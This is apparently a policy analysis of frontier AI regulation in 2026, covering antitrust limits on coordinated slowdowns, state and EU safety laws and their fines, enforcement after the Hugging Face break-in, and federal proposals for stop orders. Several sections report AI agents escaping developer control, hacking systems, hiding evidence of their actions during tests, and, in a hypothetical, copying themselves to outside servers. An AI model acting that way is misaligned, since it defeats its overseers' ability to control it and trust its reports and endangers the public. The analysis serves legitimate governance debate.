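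Labs can share technical warnings with fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats, such as the signature of an attack. Shared safety tests are probably defensible too, if they don't shut out competitors unfairly. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A federal law on joint research gives only partial protection.

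Good intentions may not protect an agreement between labs from antitrust law. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding among its members. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to release models more slowly because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument. They could try to distinguish their case by pointing out that a dangerous model harms people who never chose to buy it, but unsafe structures can also harm people who didn't buy them.

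Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. The agencies have since asked for comments on new guidelines. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found that people inside the labs worried that working together could attract antitrust scrutiny.

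### The lawsuit and the waiver

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They say the companies agreed to slow down, mainly on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported it. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers across the country. Huamani reports that they don't object to a lab that slows down by its own choice, only to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". The plaintiffs would therefore accept Anthropic's later decision to delay its own training.

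The claim looks weak on those facts, because publicly praising a rival's essay does not amount to an agreement, and none of the companies promised the others it would delay anything. A written commitment to a joint speed limit would give future plaintiffs a much better case.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in the same essay, asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (The Indian Express) reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety. Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree less than it seems, since discussing safety is legally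 very different from agreeing on a pace of development.

Antitrust officials of both parties were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both an exemption and new regulations, because the combination could protect them from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. The Indian Express reported that antitrust experts also criticised Amodei's request, saying existing legal doctrines let rivals coordinate on preventing catastrophic risk.

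Smaller competitors have the most to fear from an exemption. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Three companies that write the tests, decide who must take them and certify the auditors could make it hard for a fourth to compete. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most startups, but a startup would lose that protection once it built a model good enough to compete.

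Labs can reduce the legal risk without an exemption by asking the Justice Department for a business review, in which companies describe a plan and the department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. A favourable answer doesn't stop private lawsuits. And a department that approved common testing might still refuse to approve a joint 60-day delay, the kind of rule that would do most to slow a race.

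### Karpf's objection, and the labs' expertise

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) thinks the whole approach is a mistake. He grants that Amodei is sincere, but he expects companies to revise their safety proposals as soon as these get in their way. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf objects that banks have supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. Without that threat, he expects evaluators to act more like the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the misleading accounts of its client Enron before both collapsed.

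Pay is part of his argument. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. An evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for a job at the lab, and may hesitate to offend a future employer. If the labs pay evaluators the same salaries as their own staff, the evaluators depend on them directly.

The usual reply is that nobody outside the labs has the knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts at US government agencies, agree that expertise has become concentrated in private companies. A civil servant who had never trained a frontier model could easily write a test that misses the danger, or block a harmless release.

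That is a good reason to involve the labs' engineers, but not to let the labs control enforcement. Utilities supplied many of INPO's inspectors while the government kept the power to close plants. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring, which suggests that some outsiders also have the necessary skill if they get access. Nguyen and colleagues would let the labs pay for shared testing equipment and lend technical staff, but would not let the labs' money influence decisions about what counts as safe.

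Karpf's description of Amodei as someone who trusts the industry to regulate itself has also become less accurate. In his November essay, Amodei suggested that the government should be able to block training and releases, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A law could bind Lab C even if it did not want to join, and labs would not need an antitrust waiver to obey a legal speed limit.

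## Which promises can governments now enforce?

Three American states and the European Union already have laws that apply to every large frontier lab, including any that would refuse to join an industry body. These laws make each company answerable for following its safety framework, which labs invented as a voluntary policy. They set few safety standards of their own.

Suppose a lab's framework promises that outside experts will test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons, and the lab releases a model without that test. In 2024 the lab would have risked bad publicity, and in California it now also risks a lawsuit from the attorney general. However, the lab chose to make that promise and could have promised less.

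### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These larger developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

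The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The statute doesn't set the thresholds or define an acceptable level of risk.

The company's other duties are more specific:

- It must publish a report on each new model no later than launch, with a summary of its risk assessments.
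- It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- It must send the same office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework. Reasonable statements in good faith are exempt.

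Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a lab's contract with the federal government.

### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amend it. She had objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, is much closer to California's law.

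A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so it may be able to make the duties more precise without another statute. This difference could matter more than the fines. PYMNTS's *New York Join California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes the attorney general as the enforcer and the office as the overseer, while Davis Wright Tremaine reads the amended act as giving the department enforcement powers too.

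Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first American law to require audits of frontier labs. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor sees unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report.

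The lab chooses and pays its auditor, so Dave Karpf's comparison with Enron's accountants is relevant. But the lab and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the audit's result. Finding auditors may be the harder problem. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage, because accountants may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit.

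Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a leading lab could hardly avoid all three.

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest rules cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or AI acting outside human control. They must also secure their models and report serious incidents.

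A July 2025 code of practice explains how to do this. Companies that follow it write a safety framework, give the Commission a safety report on each model and report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show it some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

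| Law | When it applies | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general and the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for frameworks and audits | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Attorney general |
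| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | European Commission |

The fines of up to 7% of turnover that some news reports mention are for other violations of the EU AI Act, such as using AI in ways the Act bans.

### Would the fines deter a lab?

Anthropic took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $120 million a day. California's maximum fine equals about 12 minutes of revenue at that rate, and the $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals a little over half an hour.

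The EU's maximum is far larger. Three per cent of $33 billion is $990 million, or about eight days' revenue. (The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so the cap for a fast-growing lab is lower than its current sales suggest.)

Suppose Anthropic's framework required a two-week outside test, and launching without it would bring in an extra $200 million of profit. Under Becker's condition, a fine deters this only if the chance of punishment times the fine exceeds $200 million. California's $1 million fine would be too small even if Anthropic were certain to pay it. The EU's fine would deter Anthropic if it saw more than about a 20% chance (200 ÷ 990) of paying the full $990 million.

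Anthropic might estimate a lower chance, since the Commission has not yet fined any lab under these rules and could choose a smaller amount. California could multiply its fine by proving several violations, but it would need to prove more than 200 to change the result.

The example leaves out the damage to a lab's reputation and the cost of a court case, which could easily exceed $1 million. Even so, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for penalties that are tied to global annual revenue and increase with repeated violations.

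### Has anyone enforced these laws?

By early December 2026, no court or regulator had found that a frontier lab had broken any of these laws, though there had been allegations and official inquiries.

In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 and its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", as Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and has since announced no case over the model.

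The break-in at Hugging Face drew a much stronger response, mostly under older laws. In a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the attorneys general of 15 states told Sam Altman that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked the company to preserve its records and to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely. The letter was a warning, and no court had ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

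California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. A subpoena compels a company to provide information, but doesn't mean investigators have found a violation, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out. The Federal Trade Commission was also conducting an inquiry into several labs, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

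Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety work. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

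Bonta's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, not directly on SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that he is seeking court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. One defendant is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that California had relied on to restrain the company.

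The $2,500 penalty is even smaller than SB 53's, but California judges have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Misleading a million customers could then bring a penalty of up to $2.5 billion, though judges have wide discretion and might award far less. A general consumer law could therefore threaten OpenAI more than the statute California wrote for frontier AI. A court order could also change how the company tests its models.

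### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The Hugging Face incident may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. Most of the law's definitions of that term require death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no public estimate of the damage comes near the law's $1 billion threshold.

The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents at times hid evidence of their actions during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue for or against applying the definition.

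In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of experts to consider adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

### The European Commission's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their agents' break-ins before announcing them publicly, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission asked both companies about their security, use of outside evaluators and monitoring of how their models are used. Punto Informatico's Italian report *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes this as an investigation.

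A spokesperson for the European Commission said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. Opening proceedings would not mean the Commission had found that either company broke the law.

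The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market, which some lawyers think protects the labs here. According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official replied that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

Under that reading, the Commission could punish an escape but would have little power to inspect a dangerous test beforehand. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader theory, under which the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this theory some support, because it lists development among the sources of systemic risk that companies must assess. The exemption may also cover only part of the Hugging Face case, since the 15 attorneys general described only one of the two models involved as unreleased.

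On paper, California's law covers more of what a lab does internally. A lab's framework must address the risks of internal use, including those from models that get around oversight. But the summaries that labs send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public-records requests. A lab also doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it gives outsiders access for something other than development or evaluation. It could therefore use its strongest model internally for a year without telling the public anything about that model's risks.

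### Does the law reward vague promises?

Suppose two labs have the same concern about biological weapons. Lab A promises in its framework that three outside experts will approve every release, while Lab B promises "appropriate expert input". If both then launch a model after consulting one expert, Lab A has broken its framework and could owe $1 million. Lab B has probably complied, although it took no more care. Lab A therefore has a legal reason to adopt Lab B's vaguer wording.

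OpenAI defended GPT-5.3-Codex by saying that the company's framework was ambiguous, which shows how useful loose wording can be. If the case had reached court, a judge would have had to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had kept that promise.

There is little evidence so far that the laws have made frameworks vaguer. In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues had already found many of them too vague to check, and a $1 million fine is a weak reason to rewrite a policy. But larger fines would give companies more reason to be vague, as long as they write the rules they can be fined for breaking. Legislators who want to raise the penalties therefore also need someone other than the companies to set minimum requirements for what a framework contains.

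The EU's code already does some of this, and New York's new office might. Two California laws from September 2026 set up a system of independent audits and a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Newsom's experts were also to consider having an independent organisation verify that frameworks meet adequate standards. An audit that only compares a lab's conduct with its own text would find nothing wrong at Lab B.

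SB 53 also lets companies change their frameworks, but they must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. On a literal reading, a lab could drop a safeguard on June 1, launch a model on June 2 and tell the public at the end of the month. The attorney general could argue that leaving the old version online was misleading, but no court has ruled on this.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

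In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU's code. Kira Nolan's *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* compares the new framework with the older *Preparedness Framework*, which remains OpenAI's voluntary policy.

| | *Frontier Governance Framework* | *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To meet legal duties in California and the EU | To set OpenAI's own policy on severe risks |
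| Content | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control; reporting, security and incident response | Capability levels, safeguards and release decisions, partly going beyond the law |
| If OpenAI breaks it | Regulators can seek fines | Mostly criticism, unless OpenAI misled the public or the law requires the same thing |

Anthropic had made the same division in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It wrote a separate compliance framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed its promise to pause, the best-known promise in the industry, from the voluntary document, where the new law did not protect it.

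Kira Nolan warns that labs could put only the legal minimum in their compliance documents and keep their ambitious language in documents they can freely trim. This could weaken complaints like the Midas Project's, which relied on the *Preparedness Framework*. A watchdog making the same complaint today would probably have to show that OpenAI's compliance document contains the same safeguard.

SB 53 partly covers OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, because the law forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. The attorney general could sue if OpenAI advertised a safeguard in the framework that it knew it wasn't using, but this ban wouldn't stop OpenAI from openly deleting the safeguard.

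### Do disclosure laws change what labs do?

The clearest legal change is the requirement to publish safety reports on time. A large developer that released a model above the threshold weeks before its safety report, as Google and xAI did in 2025, would now break California law. Calling the model experimental wouldn't exempt the developer, because the statute defines deployment to include letting outsiders use a model.

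Labs can still argue about updates, as Google did over its Deep Think mode. SB 53 requires a report on any "substantially modified" model, but a developer's own framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial.

Timely reports also help critics respond quickly. OpenAI published its safety report together with GPT-5.3-Codex, and the Midas Project made its complaint within days. OpenAI usually published such reports and might have done so anyway, but the law makes it harder to withhold an embarrassing one. According to Kira Nolan, Anthropic similarly explained its support for SB 53 by arguing that labs can't quietly abandon a practice once the law requires it.

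Officials can learn more by questioning labs than by reading their published reports. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are OpenAI's own reports, not 80 confirmed attacks. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that labs had often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers discovered them.

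On September 16, OpenAI published new rules for disclosing incidents, promising to lean towards openness even when it was unsure an incident mattered. By then, fifteen attorneys general had demanded that it keep its records. This legal pressure may have contributed to the new rules, though customers, journalists and Congress were also asking what else had happened.

Anthropic has supported several of the state laws but now argues that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient". A lab that publishes an alarming report on a model and launches it the same day may still comply with California's disclosure rules, and SB 53 gives no official the power to block the launch.

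## Who should have the power to stop a lab?

The usual case for letting an outside body stop a lab has four premises:

- Holding back a model is expensive.
- Rivals carry on in the meantime.
- People outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a bad decision.
- A company can rewrite any rule it made for itself.

If all four are true, a lab's own promises will tend to fail when they matter most, and someone outside the lab needs the power to stop it.

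Labs have held back models even though doing so is expensive. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public for months, and OpenAI cancelled a launch it had planned for October. But the expense makes voluntary restraint unreliable, so an outside power to stop a lab matters most where managers wouldn't choose restraint themselves.

When one lab pauses, its rivals mostly carry on. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was postponing its next training run. Amodei describes how hiring can instead encourage rivals to act responsibly. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he finds that those companies nearly always take more interest in it afterwards. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,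 likes the idea but worries that candidates name a practice because they want the job. Even if they are sincere, competition for staff probably spreads practices that are easy to adopt more readily than three-month delays.

Outsiders bear a larger share of the harm when the harm is very large. Courts can make a lab pay for a hacked server, which gives its managers a reason to prevent the hack. But if a company worth $1.75 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most 17.5% of that amount. The premise is therefore strongest for catastrophes, and it better supports a narrow power over the most dangerous models than a licence requirement for every chatbot.

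The labs' rewritten safety policies support the last premise well. Governments rewrite their rules too, but repealing a federal law takes both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature, whereas Anthropic's board acted alone when it dropped the company's promise to pause.

The argument shows that labs are unreliable judges of their own models, but not that an official would judge better. An official might stop a harmless model, act too late or use the power for political ends.

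### What would the federal proposals do?

The main bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It grew out of a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

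Anthropic has made three proposals. It published a policy framework in June, circulated a draft bill that Politico published on October 16, and set out Amodei's five principles on November 30. The principles come from his second essay on pacing, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises in Japanese. OpenAI's plan is *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint from June.

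| | Anthropic's June framework | Anthropic's leaked bill | Amodei's November principles | OpenAI's blueprint | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop? | A significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities | Nothing | An imminent risk on the same scale as in the leaked bill |
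| Who decides? | The government | A federal judge, if the commerce secretary asks | A government authority | The company | The commerce secretary |
| What proof? | An outside assessment | A detailed case, which the judge examines afresh | Testing or audits under clear procedures | None, because the evaluation is only advice | A preliminary judgement, then a written finding |
| Does it cover training and internal use? | No, only deployment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
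| How long does an order last? | No limit in the summary | 45 days, renewable | 60–90 days, extendable, for the wait before a new model helps build the next | No orders | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable |
| What happens to state law? | Congress overrides it only with a federal law at least as strong | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | States can be stricter in many areas | Overrides rules on the same frontier risks | Overrides the same three kinds of rule as the leaked bill |

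Other members of Congress want someone else to decide, or want a stricter rule. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligent AI altogether (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

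OpenAI's blueprint is the weakest on stopping a lab. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. An understaffed office that missed its deadlines would let companies release models before it had finished evaluating them.

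Khan also objects that the blueprint never defines "severe risk", though several of its duties depend on the term. She compares this to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

### Two routes to a stop order

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a lab's new model, which only its staff use, keeps trying to copy itself to other companies' servers and could attack a power grid.

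Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then order the lab to stop using the model, based on a preliminary judgement and without a technical assessment. If the danger is too urgent to allow a warning, the secretary can act without one. This provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The lab has ten days to ask for a hearing, but the same secretary decides the result. To continue the halt, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order.

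No judge can review the halt before that final order, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary could therefore stop a model for six weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The act limits this abuse by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts. Still, Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when Anthropic chose it.

A lab that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, or about two hours of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate. The act's criminal penalty is more likely to deter, because an executive who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years, whereas shareholders would bear the financial penalty.

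The leaked bill starts in the same way, with an evaluator's report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But the department would then have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

According to Wiblin, the bill would make it hard for the government to stop a lab. The commerce secretary would have to sign off personally on a case explaining how and when a model could cause a catastrophe, and the government would have to prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would decide without deferring to the Commerce Department's expertise, and after 45 days the department would have to prove its whole case again. Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would clearly qualify, because the bill requires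 a danger that is "present or impending".

His example raises the question of how likely a disaster must be before the government acts. Suppose stopping a model costs $5 billion and the disaster would cost $500 billion. A stop is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1%. A judge who required disaster to be more likely than not would refuse the order even at 40%. But acting at 2% means about 49 of every 50 stops would prove unnecessary, and each one gives an unfriendly official a chance to hurt a company.

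### How did Anthropic defend the bill?

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices for discussion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his reply at length. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in emergencies, as they can when a workplace is dangerously unsafe, but he also wants safeguards against abuse of such a substantial power. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also pointed out that the draft lets a court halt internal use and takes its damage thresholds from California law.

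Mowshowitz welcomes the coverage of internal use but rejects the comparison with workplaces, because nobody can undo a permanent loss of control over AI. He would let the government stop a model first and argue about it in court soon afterwards. He also notes that the Hugging Face break-in fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that the thresholds require. (Officials could still act on the risk of a larger attack, so the low damage in that case wouldn't rule out an order.)

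The leaked bill is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own June framework. The framework listed automated AI research among the dangers that could justify blocking a model, but the bill lists only biological weapons, cyberattacks and escape from the developer's control. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also proposed in June that evaluators be rated and assigned to labs, so that companies couldn't shop for a lenient one. The bill doesn't require evaluators to have a licence. Cimino said Anthropic was still working on that problem.

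Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* offers a more sympathetic explanation, that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken the shutdown power if they didn't trust the president's administration with it. Anthropic had reason to distrust the administration after its disputes with the government that year.

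### Should federal law replace state law?

A single national rulebook would spare labs from satisfying several states at once. Congress may also be unable to pass a safety law without one, since Cimino reports that some members are reluctant to support a law that doesn't limit regulation elsewhere. But states would give up existing laws for a federal system that might take years to work.

Khan warns that if Congress overrides state law before federal standards and testing methods exist, neither state nor federal rules will be in force. She was writing about OpenAI's blueprint, but the FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. Its override appears to take effect as soon as the bill becomes law, while large labs get a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. Congress could fix this by delaying the override until the federal duties begin.

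The leaked bill went further by listing the power to halt a model over an imminent catastrophic risk among the powers that states would lose. The drafters failed to connect this clause to the part that overrides state law, so states would have kept the power under that text. But Wiblin finds it hard to see any purpose for the clause other than taking that power away.

Anthropic conceded that its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino said the new version would make clearer that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. Wiblin objects that states still couldn't order a shutdown. In November Amodei asked for federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas. This is much closer to what the critics wanted, but it is a principle and not yet a bill.

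### Can regulators do the job?

Regulated companies often gain a lot of influence over their regulators. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in the Freedom Bunker article that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He expects large labs with many lawyers to write the rules and keep newcomers out. The leaked bill makes this worry more credible, because a lab drafted the terms on which the government could stop it.

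The FRONTIER Act limits the burden on newcomers by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. It also requires public consultation on new rules. These provisions help, but a large lab can answer a technical consultation more easily than a startup or charity can.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't switch off the copies on other people's computers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Applied strictly, this requirement would prevent anyone from publishing a frontier model's weights. That would leave the strongest AI with a few companies and governments, and outside researchers would lose models they can study without a lab's permission.

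A stop order does little good once people have downloaded an open model's weights. An order under the FRONTIER Act covers modified copies of a model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, so it probably wouldn't reach a stranger who already had the weights. Any check on an open model therefore has to come before release. Congress could limit that check to models that show dangerous abilities in testing.

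Officials may also lack the skill to make these decisions. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress towards improving itself, and the government lacks the model access and technical staff it would need. She suggests that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier labs to cover. Without such a team, the government may depend on an evaluator the lab chose.

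An agency's shortage of skilled staff can help or hinder the labs, depending on the approval rule. If a model can launch unless officials object in time, an overloaded agency approves everything by default. If a model needs approval first, the same agency delays every model, including safe ones. Legislators therefore have to decide whether a model can launch when the agency hasn't reached a decision.

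### Would a stop help China?

Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a 90-day halt could shrink that lead by a quarter to a half. This is a serious objection to long or repeated halts that apply only to American companies.

This argument is weaker against the waiting period Amodei proposes, because labs could keep using their older models for research. As with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the delay would set research back a lot only if new models sped it up sharply, and the case for studying those models first would then be stronger too. Amodei would combine the wait with limits on exports to China and talks on safety. In a footnote to his essay, he welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

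### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense

A government with power over AI labs might also use that power to get AI for itself. In early 2026, the Department of Defense wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI made a deal to supply the department, according to JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

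Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views, had skipped the procedure Congress set and had denied it due process, according to Lawfare's summary. A second Lawfare analysis argues that Congress wrote the law behind the designation to deal with foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company over a contract dispute. The department reaffirmed the designation on June 3, and Anthropic challenged that decision too (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

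The department has a fair point that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses what it buys. But it could have acted on that principle by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The designation also pressured other contractors not to deal with Anthropic, which made refusing the government's terms dangerous for any lab.

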